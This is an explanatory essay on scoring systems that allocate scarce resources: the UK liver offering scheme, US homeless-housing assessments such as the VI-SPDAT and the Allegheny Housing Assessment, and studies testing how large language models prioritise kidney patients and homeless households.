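Allen, Taylor and colleagues report in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years. Patients lived longer from the day they joined the list, and survival after a transplant did not get worse.

Over a longer period, the early improvement has not held in every year. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, groups patients by the year they joined the list. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% died or became too ill for a transplant within a year, compared with 6% to 12% since. The share within two years was 12% to 14% before the scheme and has been 9% to 14% since. Survival one year after a transplant has not changed significantly. The pandemic explains some of the variation, since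 NHSBT suspended offers to named patients for over three months in 2020 and several centres later closed temporarily.

The scheme also moved livers from younger to older patients. The median age of adults joining the list for a non-emergency transplant has stayed between 54 and 56, so an ageing list doesn't explain the shift. BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported in 2023 that before the scheme, people aged 26 to 39 waited about 40 days longer than people over 60, and that the gap had since grown to 156 days.

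Over the same period, death rates on the waiting list became more equal across ages, which is the strongest defence of the shift. If older patients used to die more often while they waited, giving them more livers evened out the chances of surviving the wait. Whether the scheme became fairer to the young depends on whether fairness means an equal wait or an equal risk of dying during it.

### A wrong prediction: patients with cancer

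A score can fail because it predicts badly or because it predicts the wrong thing. The UK score predicted badly for patients with liver cancer. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) drew attention to the problem in a letter to the medical journal the Lancet, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*. Narayanan and colleagues explain that the waiting-list model predicted longer survival for a patient with cancer than for an otherwise identical patient without it. The predicted need of cancer patients was therefore too low, and in the first three years the score rarely allocated them a liver.

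The separate versions of the model may have caused this. Each was trained on different patients, and those with cancer may have been younger or healthier in other ways. Each version could then look reasonable on its own. The fault showed only when somebody entered the same patient twice, once with cancer and once without.

Narayanan and colleagues compare the case with a model that rated pneumonia patients as being at lower risk if they also had asthma. In the data, patients with asthma were at lower risk, but only because hospitals had sent them to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed intensive care would have denied these patients the treatment that kept them safe.

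Defenders of the liver score replied that young people with cancer tend to have more stable livers, and that their cancer often returns after an early transplant. These points might justify a low priority for some of them, but they don't explain why cancer itself should increase a patient's predicted survival without a transplant.

NHSBT updated the models in October 2022. In May 2023 it removed hospital inpatient status from the models for patients without cancer, although this status had helped to predict survival in the data. In April 2025, patient groups were still asking whether the change for cancer patients had worked.

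### A wrong target: younger patients

The five-year limit is a fault that more accurate models would not fix. In the example, Gwen came second even though we assumed that every prediction was correct, because the models predict survival over five years rather than over a lifetime.

The developers chose five years because data for that period was readily available and data from longer follow-up was not. In 2015, three years before the launch, a patient group warned them that this limit would make the score underestimate how much younger patients stood to gain. Narayanan and colleagues quote the warning and point out that public explanations of the score concentrate on the facts that go into it. Readers can easily miss the choice of what to predict, which may affect fairness more than those facts do.

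In November 2023, a Financial Times investigation, summarised by Narayanan and colleagues, brought the issue to a wider public. It followed Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who had found out about the score by accident. When she asked the health service how the score worked, staff repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand. She learned that her doctors could not override it and that she could not appeal. She saw how much her age counted against her by using an online calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon who had studied the score.

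Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. NHSBT answered that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in the past three financial years, and another 285 by other routes. Trivedi's claim was therefore too strong, but about two-thirds of these patients received livers outside the score, in some cases presumably because a doctor could choose them.

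Trivedi and Nigel Heaton, a transplant surgeon interviewed by BBC News, also appealed to responsibility. Both said that younger patients had often been born with liver disease or developed it early, while some older patients had become ill through drinking. This is the "own fault" argument that Bunnik rejects, and the five-year limit can be criticised without it. Heaton also made a stronger argument, that younger patients may not die soon but deteriorate while they wait, which makes a later transplant less likely to succeed. The score doesn't measure the harm caused by delay, because it compares a transplant today with no transplant.

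Whether five years is the wrong target depends on the scheme's aim. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* says the scheme should increase the years of life gained from transplants and reduce deaths on the waiting list. The five-year limit clearly undermines the first aim but may help the second. NHSBT's chief nurse defended the scheme to BBC News by saying it prevents deaths and helps "those who are most in need". That is a reasonable defence of a rule based on need, but not of one presented as maximising benefit.

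Counting whole lifetimes could, however, lead to avoidable deaths. Gwen has an 80% chance of surviving the next year without a transplant, and Hugh has a 36% chance. Giving Hugh this liver and Gwen a later one might save them both, but a lifetime score would put Gwen first, and Hugh would probably die. Most participants in the American kidney survey preferred younger patients, but nobody told them which patients could safely wait. *Benefit in liver transplantation*, a survey of medical staff, patients and students, asked how much a patient's capacity to benefit should count against urgency, which is a separate question from whether a 30-year-old should come before a 60-year-old.

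There is therefore strong evidence that the score has the wrong target if the aim is to gain the most life. Its predictions about age may also be wrong. In the Scottish data, the model predicted that older patients would survive less than a third as long as younger ones with equally severe disease. Age may make that much difference, but the researchers warn of short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data. For instance, once patients receive a transplant, nobody can observe how long they would have lived without it, and the sickest patients often receive one first.

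### What patients asked for, and the review

PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025) reproduces a joint response that seven patient organisations sent to NHSBT in April 2025 about its review of the scheme. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease that often begins in early adulthood. The groups accepted that fewer people had died on the waiting list. They asked NHSBT to reconsider how age counts, to look beyond five years, and to publish the calculation in a form that patients could understand and other experts could check.

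They also wanted quality of life to count. One patient, who received a liver at 39 after more than three years, wrote: "I wasn't living; I was existing." Another described an itch so severe that sleep was almost impossible. The score doesn't count relief from such suffering as a benefit unless the suffering also threatens the patient's life. Oregon's experience shows the danger of rating the value of people's lives, but a score could count how much patients suffer while they wait without reducing the value it assigns to the years they live afterwards. The groups acknowledged that quality of life is hard to compare across liver diseases.

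The review's draft recommendations appeared in September 2025. According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, a statement on the draft, they include:

- a simpler score based on need, with clinical factors and quality of life added to UKELD
- no use of age as an unadjusted variable
- extra points for certain diagnoses
- an appeals process and a public calculator for scores

Moving from benefit to need would change the value that NHSBT's liver committee approved in 2015. The 2013 simulation suggests this would do little harm, since allocating by need prevented as many deaths and lost only 75 of 5,262 patient-years. The advice on age is harder to assess. If older patients die sooner at the same level of disease, more of them will die on the list under a score that ignores age. Narayanan and colleagues also dislike removing age, and suggest collecting better data or limiting how far recipients' ages may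 depart from what society considers fair. Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society, told BBC News that any change in favour of one group will disadvantage another.

Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the implementation of its recommendations. Rowe had co-written the 2023 letter about implausible predictions. NHSBT's statisticians have begun to examine what effects the recommendations would have, but *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, published in July 2026, still describes the Transplant Benefit Score as the rule in use. PSC Support wants doctors to keep their freedom to allocate livers from donors whose hearts have stopped until the new system has proved fair. It notes that previously agreed changes to the scheme had still not been carried out after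 more than five years.

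## Housing for homeless people: when need is measured by a questionnaire or a prediction

NHSBT had to choose between need and benefit when allocating livers, but the US federal government has largely made that choice for the communities that allocate housing. Since 2012, the Department of Housing and Urban Development has required the communities it funds to assess homeless people in a standard way and put the most vulnerable first, according to CESTTRR's *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (2023), the report of a Los Angeles research project. Communities still have to work out who is most vulnerable.

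Most people assessed for homeless housing will not get a place. In 2019, Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, assessed more than 2,000 eligible households, and about 800 places became available, according to its Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026). Some places were in permanent supportive housing, which combines a long-term home with services, and others were in programmes such as rapid rehousing, which helps people rent for a limited time.

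### One point for an eviction

The most widely used measure has been the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT). The consulting firm OrgCode and the nonprofit Community Solutions released this free questionnaire in 2013. By 2015 more than a quarter of the roughly 400 regional bodies that coordinate American homeless services reported using it.

A worker asks about housing, health, drug use, trauma and trouble with the law, then adds up points for the answers. A Canadian version, *Vulnerability Index* (2023), gives one point to people who have been homeless for at least six of the past 12 months and another to anyone who has ever been evicted or has never had a home in their own name. An eviction twenty years ago therefore counts as much as six months of recent homelessness. The total places people in a high, moderate or low group. According to Homeless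 Hub (2018), people in the low group are directed towards ordinary affordable housing.

### Unreliable answers and unequal scores

*Reliability and Validity of the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT)* examined the records of 1,495 people who answered the questionnaire between 2014 and 2016. It found problems with the questionnaire's reliability, which includes how consistently it scores the same person, and its validity, which is whether it measures what it should. Total scores did not significantly predict who would return to homeless services.

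CESTTRR's interviews with 20 service providers and 10 clients suggest why scores might vary. Workers often asked these very personal questions at the first meeting, before clients had much reason to trust them. One interviewee said that people arriving somewhere new could still be in shock and leave out details without realising it. Another described preparing clients a week or two ahead when the agency wanted to help them score higher. Two people in the same situation could easily get different scores because one had a more patient caseworker.

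The scores also differed by race. In *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing*, Cheng, Drayton and colleagues (2024) found that among single adults in Allegheny County, white clients averaged 8.4 points and Black clients 7.5. Black and white clients with the same score were equally likely to get a place in a housing programme. But because Black clients scored lower on average, 14.5% of their assessments led to a place, compared with 17.6% for white clients.

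CESTTRR compared 71,747 assessments from Los Angeles with what happened to people over the next two years. Black and Latino clients generally scored lower than white clients even when they were more likely to come to harm. A lower average alone doesn't prove bias, since one group might be in less danger, but these results make that explanation hard to accept. For clients as a whole, the questionnaire predicted harm only slightly better than guessing.

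Hennepin County, Minnesota, voted to drop the questionnaire in March 2020, citing a study that found it unfairly favoured white people (Hennepin County, 2020). That December, OrgCode announced that it would phase the questionnaire out. It agreed with critics that the questionnaire was not designed with racial or gender equity in mind, but said that whenever it tried to include race or gender as a factor, it was advised that this would violate fair housing law. OrgCode also blamed the way communities used the questionnaire. It had meant the score to be one of several pieces of information, followed by a full assessment, but many communities let the score determine who got housing.

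This defence is only partly convincing. Communities did misuse the tool, and *Looking Back at the VI-SPDAT Before Moving Forward* (National Alliance to End Homelessness, 2022) adds that some communities had no proper training. But a score that barely predicts harm is a poor guide even when used alongside other information.

### Allegheny County: harms predicted from records

In August 2020, Allegheny County replaced the questionnaire with the Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA). Most clients answer no questions about their vulnerability for the AHA, which uses county records, such as those on jail, health care, child welfare and earlier homelessness, but does not use race. The original version had three models, each predicting one harm over the next 12 months: hospitalization for mental illness, a jail booking, or four or more emergency room visits. The county combined the predictions into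 a score from 1 to 10.

These harms are proxies for need, and the records capture them only when somebody comes into contact with a public service. A person too frightened to go to hospital may look safer than one who goes often. The data on the two medical harms also cover only care paid for by Medicaid. The models don't predict domestic or sexual violence at all, so staff ask about domestic violence separately and refer victims to programmes with beds reserved for them. Still, the proxies reflect some dangers they don't measure directly. In an early check, people in the top tenth for predicted risk were about twice as likely as everyone else to die within a year.

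The most surprising omission from the original three harms was homelessness, which the county added as a fourth in August 2025. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026) shows how poorly the earlier version predicted it. The last three columns of the table below give the probability that a person who suffers the harm has a higher score than one who doesn't, so 0.50 is no better than chance.

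| Harm within a year | Clients affected | VI-SPDAT | AHA before update | AHA after update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stay for mental illness | 12% | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Jail booking | 16% | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Four or more emergency visits | 24% | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Shelter stay or contact with street outreach | 32% | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

For five years, the county ranked people for housing with a score that barely predicted who would stay homeless. As with the liver score, the main fault was the choice of target.

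Housing protects people, so if the county had trained its updated models on everyone, they might have learned that high-risk clients do well, just as the pneumonia model learned that patients with asthma were at low risk. The county therefore trained them only on people who had not received housing, and gave more weight to those who resembled the people who had. For example, if three out of four people with similar records were housed, the fourth would count four times.

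### Half the score for homelessness

Future homelessness now makes up half of the score, and each of the other harms makes up a sixth. The following example applies the county's points to two invented clients. Iris is very likely to stay homeless but unlikely to suffer the other harms, while Jack is often in jail and the emergency room but will probably find somewhere to live.

| | Iris | Jack |
|---|---|---|
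| Hospital stay for mental illness | 1 | 1 |
| Jail booking | 1 | 5 |
| Four or more emergency visits | 1 | 5 |
| Old total | 3 | 11 |
| Homelessness | 15 | 3 |
| New total | 18 | 14 |

The new score puts Iris ahead of Jack, who came first under the old one. If homelessness counted only as much as each of the other harms, Iris would get 5 points for it and Jack 1, and Jack would still lead by 12 to 8. The county justifies including homelessness by citing evidence that these programmes nearly eliminate it. It doesn't explain why homelessness should count three times as much as going to jail, which is a moral judgement that no prediction can settle.

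The change also moves housing from women to men, because 38% of men and 26% of women in the data were homeless again within a year. Among single adults with the top score, the share of women fell from 30% to 23%. Among the families most likely to get a place, the share headed by women fell from 83% to 71%. The county concludes that the update "does not substantially shift the allocation of resources", which is true of race but not of sex. The records may understate women's homelessness, since someone who stays with a friend or a violent partner to avoid the street has no contact with a shelter or an outreach team.

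### More equal scores, but not more equal housing

Cheng and colleagues compared 6,542 assessments from before and after the county introduced the AHA. Black and white clients received similar AHA scores, and high scorers became more likely to get a place, but the gap between the two groups remained.

| | Black clients | White clients |
|---|---|---|
| Got a place, before the AHA | 14.5% | 17.6% |
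| Got a place, after the AHA | 19.5% | 23.3% |
| Answered the backup questionnaire | 11.8% | 24.5% |
| Got a place, among those who answered it | 15.4% | 30.0% |

The backup questionnaire is for people whose records contain too little information for a reliable prediction, such as recent arrivals. This was more often true of white clients. When priority was based on the AHA score, Black and white clients got places at similar rates, so most of the remaining gap seems to come from the backup questionnaire.

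It is harder to say whether the backup is unfair. White clients were more often chronically homeless or disabled, which can make people eligible for more programmes. After Cheng and colleagues accounted for such differences, the racial gap among people assessed with the backup was no longer statistically significant, but they had only 399 of these assessments and could not rule out a gap. The pandemic may also have affected the results. One of the researchers, Rhema Vaithianathan, had led the development of the AHA, so the team had no obvious reason to understate its success. On its web page about the tool, *Improving Prioritization of Housing Services*, the county says that the model has been shown to improve equity in how housing is allocated, but the evidence supports this only for the scores, not for the places people received.

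### How caseworkers depart from the score

The backup questionnaire also gives caseworkers some discretion. They must use it in certain situations, such as when a client is fleeing domestic violence, but they sometimes use it in others and record a reason. The higher of the two scores counts, so a caseworker who thinks a client's predicted score is too low can use the questionnaire to try to raise it. The two scores were uncorrelated among people who had both, so whether a caseworker asks the questions can make a large difference to a client's place in the queue.

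Staff can also discuss a case together if the score doesn't fit what a client has told them, and a coordinator makes the final referral. Cheng and colleagues say strict eligibility rules leave these workers less freedom than workers who make decisions about bail or child protection. Staff also remove people from the waiting list if they can't reach them for an update within 45 days, unless they are in a shelter or enrolled with an outreach team. The people who are hardest to reach may be among the most vulnerable, so this rule could remove some of the people the score is meant to prioritize.

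In *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI Used in Homeless Services*, Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023) used comic strips to ask both groups about a system of this kind. The strips presented the system's design choices separately, starting with its intended task, so that people could comment on each one. Cheng and colleagues cite the study for the concerns that official records may not reflect a person's past or urgent needs, and that the predicted harms may not capture what being homeless is like for them.

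Many clients in the county's focus groups welcomed a shorter assessment that didn't make them relive traumatic events, but they worried about missing or wrong records. Sparing people painful questions also takes away their chance to mention what the records leave out. Caseworker discretion is useful mainly because a caseworker may still hear that information.

### Los Angeles: the questionnaire rewritten

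Los Angeles kept using a questionnaire and tried to improve it. From 2020 to 2023, researchers on the CESTTRR project worked with a planning group of officials and funders and a 20-member advisory board, about three-quarters of whom had been homeless. The board helped decide what the score should predict. In Allegheny County, by contrast, the focus groups with clients took place in early 2020, more than a year after staff had presented early results from the model.

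The two groups chose harms such as jail, hospital stays, psychiatric holds and death. Most resemble Allegheny County's, probably because both places needed outcomes already in official records. Involving people who had been homeless may therefore have changed the target less than one might expect.

It had more effect on the questions. A computer first picked the questions that best predicted harm and assigned points to each. The board and planning group thought an early version was too short and left out important subjects, so the researchers revised it. The final version has 19 questions instead of 35. Board members rewrote those they found unclear or distressing, voted on the wording and tested it in role plays. Under the new instructions, workers should not use the questionnaire at a first meeting. They should find a private place and ask whether the client is comfortable with them as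 the interviewer.

The researchers tested the new points on people whose data they had not used to set the points. Their measure of accuracy rose by 11%. Their measure of racial bias, which compared each group with white clients, fell from 5.9% to 0.7% for Black clients and from 3.2% to 0.2% for Latino clients. Fairness and accuracy could both improve here because the old questionnaire was so poor at both.

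These results are limited because the test used answers to the old questions, given between 2015 and 2018, while clients will now answer reworded questions in a different setting. CESTTRR expects the changes to make clients more open, as intended, but different answers could make the points less accurate or less fair. In a pilot with 18 case managers and 49 clients, people preferred the new version. The pilot was not designed to show whether the new answers predict harm, so CESTTRR recommends regularly checking who actually gets housing.

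### Choosing between whole policies

The conflict between need and benefit remains under the federal rule, because even a perfect measure of vulnerability wouldn't show who would gain most from a particular place. CESTTRR points out that some people with high scores may manage with less intensive help, while some with lower scores need supportive housing. *Predicting and Reducing Homelessness in Allegheny County*, from the county's Department of Human Services, reports that most people leave shelters on their own within weeks, so housing them reduces homelessness less than housing people who would otherwise stay much longer.

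Phebe Vayanos, one of the researchers behind the Los Angeles revision, and other colleagues have worked on a way to ask people about this conflict. Participants compare the expected results of whole policies, as in the heart transplant study by Zilberstein and colleagues, rather than choosing between two homeless people. Suppose a city has three options, with these invented results after a year.

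| Policy | Highly vulnerable people housed | Other people housed |
|---|---|---|
| A: highest scores first | 110 | 430 |
| B: largest expected benefit first | 80 | 520 |
| C: the most intensive help for the highest scores | 120 | 380 |

Suppose housing one highly vulnerable person is worth *k* points and housing anyone else is worth one. A participant who prefers A to B accepts housing 90 fewer other people to house 30 more highly vulnerable ones, so *k* must be greater than 3. If the participant also prefers A to C, *k* must be less than 5, because housing ten more highly vulnerable people was not worth housing 50 fewer others. No further questions are needed, because A is the best of the three policies for any value of *k* between 3 and 5.

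The method can also make a cautious recommendation from fewer answers. After the first question, *k* could be anything above 3, so C might be better than A. But at the lowest possible value of *k*, A is worth 760 points and C only 740, so a designer who wants the best guaranteed result would choose A.

A participant who only had to choose between housing one highly vulnerable person and housing one other person would probably pick the highly vulnerable person every time. That choice would fit all three policies, and it would not show how many other people the participant was willing to leave without a home.

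But comparing policies makes the forecasts more important, because the researchers must predict how many people each policy would house. They must also decide who counts as highly vulnerable. If they used the old VI-SPDAT scores, the first column would leave out many Black clients in serious danger, and participants couldn't see this from the table.

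## Large language models asked who should get the kidney or the housing

Researchers built the scores in Allegheny County and Los Angeles to allocate housing. Large language models (LLMs), which are trained on very large amounts of text and run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have no such specific purpose. But anyone can describe two patients or two families to a chatbot and ask who should come first. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) warns that people who allocate scarce services may feel pressure to do this, and calls the practice "vibe prioritization".

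### Old questions for nine models

Dickerson and colleagues asked nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and two versions of DeepSeek, questions about who should get a kidney that people had already answered for Freedman's, McElfresh's and Boerstler's teams. An LLM can answer the same question differently each time, so the researchers asked each question 30 or 60 times and compared the spread of answers with the spread among people.

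The people whose answers Dickerson and colleagues used had no specified medical training, although Euronews' *Who deserves a transplant?* (2026) compares the chatbots with "human doctors". Doctors might have answered differently, as health professionals did in the Australian study that Bunnik describes.

The models did well on clear cases. When one patient was better on every attribute, usually more than 90% of people chose that patient, and so did the models. When two patients differed only in age or drinking, the models generally chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker, as most people did.

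When two patients differed only in their number of children, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the one with one child over the one with two in 92% of runs, while most people favoured the larger family. Dickerson and colleagues suggest that some models treat family ties as less relevant. But this model may have favoured whichever patient came first. The patient with fewer children came first in every pair of this kind, and when the researchers reversed the order, the model changed its choice on 5 of the 14 questions, all five of which involved dependants.

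On the contested pairs from Boerstler's study, most models often chose the patient most people had not chosen. They gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and working hours after surgery, and less to waiting time and obesity. Some of the majorities were very small, though. In the pair shown earlier, a model that always chose Patient B would contradict the majority, but so did 47% of people's choices.

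### Drinking above age

The models' priorities are easiest to see in the eight patient profiles from the kidney exchange survey. Every model agreed with people on which two profiles ranked highest and which two ranked lowest. The table shows how often people and four of the models chose each of the other profiles.

| Profile | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
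| 30, heavy drinker, healthy | 63% | 60% | 57% | 43% | 68% |
| 70, light drinker, healthy | 56% | 58% | 72% | 68% | 47% |
| 30, heavy drinker, cancer in remission | 44% | 42% | 29% | 34% | 54% |
| 70, light drinker, cancer in remission | 36% | 41% | 43% | 51% | 31% |

People cared more about age than about drinking, and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the profiles in the same order as they did. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 3 gave drinking the most weight. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the light drinker over the heavy drinker regardless of the patients' age or health.

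Both DeepSeek models did the same with age. They would give the kidney to a 30-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission over a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drinks, although the survey scores predict that most people would choose the older patient. Keswani and colleagues found in interviews that some people also follow a strict order of importance, but a model that follows one can apply it to everyone who asks.

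These priorities also depended on how the researchers asked. When they asked each question in a separate chat, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku switched from putting drinking first to putting age first. In the same test, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose whoever was labelled "Patient A" when a young heavy drinker competed with an old light drinker in equal health. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro put drinking above age when the researchers raised its temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers more random. A hospital using such a model could therefore change who gets the kidney by adjusting a setting unrelated to ethics.

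### One answer, and almost no coin flips

On the 14 questions taken from McElfresh's study, 17.3% of people's answers differed from the majority's. Dickerson and colleagues found that each of eight models departed from its own usual answers less often, with rates ranging from 0.2% for Llama 3.3 to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The comparison may seem unfair, since the human figure mostly reflects disagreement between different people, while the other figures come from asking one model repeatedly. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would use one model again and again, so it matters whether that model's answers represent the range of human opinion. This is reasonable, but the adapted kidney exchange program ignored minority views in the same way, so the problem isn't specific to LLMs.

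People and models differed more clearly on coin flips. People asked for one in 30% of their answers to McElfresh's questions, while most models almost never did. Claude 3.5 Haiku did so most often of the models, but still much less than people. The models also rarely chose "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" when one of these replaced the coin flip.

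Dickerson and colleagues recommend that any tool used for such decisions show several plausible answers and how often each would come up. Those frequencies would have to come from people, because Llama 3.3's would show users near-unanimity on questions that divide the public.

### Training a model on 3,960 human choices

The researchers then tried fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples. They used answers from 132 people in McElfresh's study, each of whom had judged 40 pairs of patients. They used each person's first 30 answers (3,960 in total) for training and the last 10 for testing.

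An LLM stores what it has learned in large grids of numbers, and adjusting all of them takes a lot of computation. Dickerson and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which leaves each grid *W* unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner grids, *B* × *A*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. Training changes only the numbers in *B* and *A*, which total about 262,000 if *B* has 32 columns and *A* has 32 rows.

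The table shows how many of the test answers each model predicted correctly. For comparison, the researchers trained a small neural network and a decision tree from scratch on the same answers.

| Model | No coin option: before | No coin option: after | Coin option: before | Coin option: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | 54.3% | 69.3% | 40.9% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 56.9% | 73.6% | 45.9% | 59.4% |
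| Qwen 3 (14 billion) | 58.0% | 76.7% | 45.2% | 65.8% |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion) | 56.1% | 72.1% | 41.4% | 56.4% |
| Small neural network | – | 76.6% | – | 66.6% |
| Decision tree | – | 77.6% | – | 64.4% |

Before fine-tuning, the four LLMs predicted people's choices only slightly better than guessing. Fine-tuning improved all of them, and they began to favour lighter drinkers and patients with more dependants about as often as people did.

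But the best of them, with 14 billion adjustable numbers, did no better than a decision tree that uses at most four yes-or-no questions about each pair. With 1,320 test answers, a difference of one percentage point could easily be chance. The tree fits on one printed page, so a patient who came second could see why. Once a designer has reduced each patient to three numbers, there seems to be no reason to use an LLM to weigh those numbers.

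An LLM might be more useful for extracting facts from a doctor's or caseworker's notes, which a decision tree can't read. A simple published rule could then weigh those facts. Dickerson and colleagues didn't test this, and errors in reading the notes could be as harmful as bad weights.

Fine-tuning also taught the models to recommend coin flips, but often on the wrong questions. More than 60% of their coin flips were on questions where the person had chosen a patient, and they did not recommend one on more than 75% of the questions where the person had asked for a coin flip. If a hospital acted on these answers, a patient with a clearly stronger claim could lose the kidney in a coin flip.

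The researchers also tested whether a model could imitate one person. They showed each LLM 20 of a person's choices and asked it to predict that person's other 20. The best model got 64% right. GPT-4o got 57% right with the examples and 61% without them. Small neural networks trained separately on each person's 20 choices got 82% right, so the examples contained enough information to predict much of what each person would do, but the LLMs didn't use it well.

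### Newer models and the patient who smoked

All nine models in the kidney study date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out between February and April 2026. It tested seven of the 12 both with and without extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering, for a total of 19 versions.

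The questions were about blame. Two patients need the same kidney and differ only in that Patient B drank heavily, used drugs or smoked. Patient B has stopped since the diagnosis, is unlikely to start again, and has the same prospects after surgery as Patient A. So the only reason to pass over Patient B is past behaviour, unlike in the kidney exchange survey.

In an earlier study with these questions, 67.6% of people gave the kidney to Patient A, 3.2% gave it to Patient B and the rest wanted a random choice. Of the LLMs' answers, 82.6% were "decide randomly".

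The scenarios also varied what Patient B had known about the risk. This hardly changed people's ratings, so the table gives their average over all the scenarios. The ratings run from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| | People | LLMs, if B knew the risk | LLMs, if B couldn't easily have known |
|---|---|---|---|
| B was responsible for the behaviour | 5.95 | 6.38 | 3.87 |
| B was responsible for the kidney failure | 5.17 | 5.07 | 2.08 |
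| It is B's own fault if A gets the kidney | 4.84 | 3.82 | 1.45 |
| Deciding on the basis of the behaviour is unfair | 3.90 | 5.30 | 6.21 |
| Gave the kidney to A | 67.6% | 24.2% | 7.5% |

When Patient B knew the risk, the LLMs held B about as responsible for the kidney failure as the people did, but they were much less willing than the people were to let that decide who got the kidney. This is the judgment-consequence gap in the title. The LLMs also assigned far less responsibility when Patient B could not easily have known the risk, and treated a patient who had received false information much the same way.

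If reflecting human values means predicting what people choose, these models fail badly. But Bunnik rejects the "own fault" argument even though the public supports it, and would presumably prefer the models' answers. It also seems fairer to blame people less for risks they couldn't have known about. Hosseini and colleagues say they aim to describe the difference without endorsing either side.

The researchers argue that the models follow a stable principle of equal treatment. In a separate test, they examined 279 responses in which a model rated Patient B as highly responsible and still chose at random. In 97% of these, the written reasoning mentioned B's responsibility and gave fairness as the reason to set it aside. However, the researchers sorted the responses with a keyword search that they call coarse, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always show what produced its answer.

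Training could also explain the result, because companies train models on human ratings that penalise answers that look discriminatory. Hosseini and colleagues think this can't be the whole explanation, because the models also rate choosing recipients by their behaviour as unfair. But training that discourages discrimination would probably produce that judgement too.

The models also followed the principle less consistently when they answered each question in a separate chat, which is closer to how a doctor might use one. The share of random choices fell to 64%, from 82.6% in sessions where a model answered many related questions in a row. The models disagreed with one another, too. Llama 4 Scout gave the kidney to Patient A almost every time, while GPT-5.4 mini gave it to Patient B in about a fifth of its answers. A patient's chances could therefore depend on which model the hospital used.

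The frequent random choices seem to contradict the earlier study, in which models almost never flipped a coin. When the researchers reworded the random option as "flip a coin", five of the 12 models still chose it 73.5% of the time, so wording doesn't explain the difference. Hosseini and colleagues point instead to how the patients differed. In the earlier study, patients differed in attributes such as age, number of dependants and general health, which could seem a legitimate basis for a choice. Here they differed only in past behaviour, which would not affect their prospects after surgery. That explanation is plausible, but Llama 3.3 is the only model in both studies, so some of the change may come from newer models. Testing the newer models on the earlier questions would help to settle this.

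### Ranking homeless households

Pokharel and colleagues compared LLMs with a real allocation system. They worked from the answers that homeless households in St. Louis gave between 2021 and 2024 to the VI-SPDAT and to a questionnaire about medical frailty. To keep the records confidential, they used only models they could run on their own computers.

LLMs rank long lists unreliably, so the researchers showed them two households at a time and asked which should get transitional housing, a longer-term programme with support. The other household would get emergency shelter. The researchers included each possible pair with a probability of 0.4, so 100 households would give about 1,980 of the 4,950 pairs.

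A method called Rank Centrality turned the answers into a ranking. It uses a random walk that keeps moving from one household to another that the language model placed above it. The more time the walk would spend at a household, the higher that household ranks. The method is closely related to the Bradley-Terry model and gives similar results when Bradley-Terry describes the choices well.

The rankings changed from run to run, differed between models and did not match the official scores. They also predicted caseworkers' decisions less well than the official scores did, although those scores weren't good predictors either.

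Some of these failures are more serious than others. The VI-SPDAT barely predicted harm in Los Angeles, so a ranking that departs from it could be an improvement. Caseworkers know things that the questionnaires don't record, which limits how well any model could predict their decisions. Inconsistency is harder to excuse, because a household's place on the list shouldn't change when somebody runs the same program again.

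In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) studied this inconsistency in more detail, using data on homelessness and on emergency department patients. They measured whether a model's answers contradict one another within a run and whether separate runs produce the same ranking.

For contradictions within a run, they counted cycles of three. Suppose a model puts household P above Q, Q above R and R above P, and puts all three above S. If *n* is the number of households and *s* is the number of others that a household beats, the number of cycles is

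*n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 − the sum of *s*(*s* − 1)/2 over all households

Four households can form four different groups of three, and a group is not a cycle if one household beats the other two. P, Q and R each beat two others, so each rules out one group. S beats nobody and rules out none, which leaves 4 − 3 = 1 cycle. The coefficient of consistency, ζ, is 1 minus the number of cycles divided by the maximum possible, which is two for four households, so ζ = 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. A model with no cycles scores 1.

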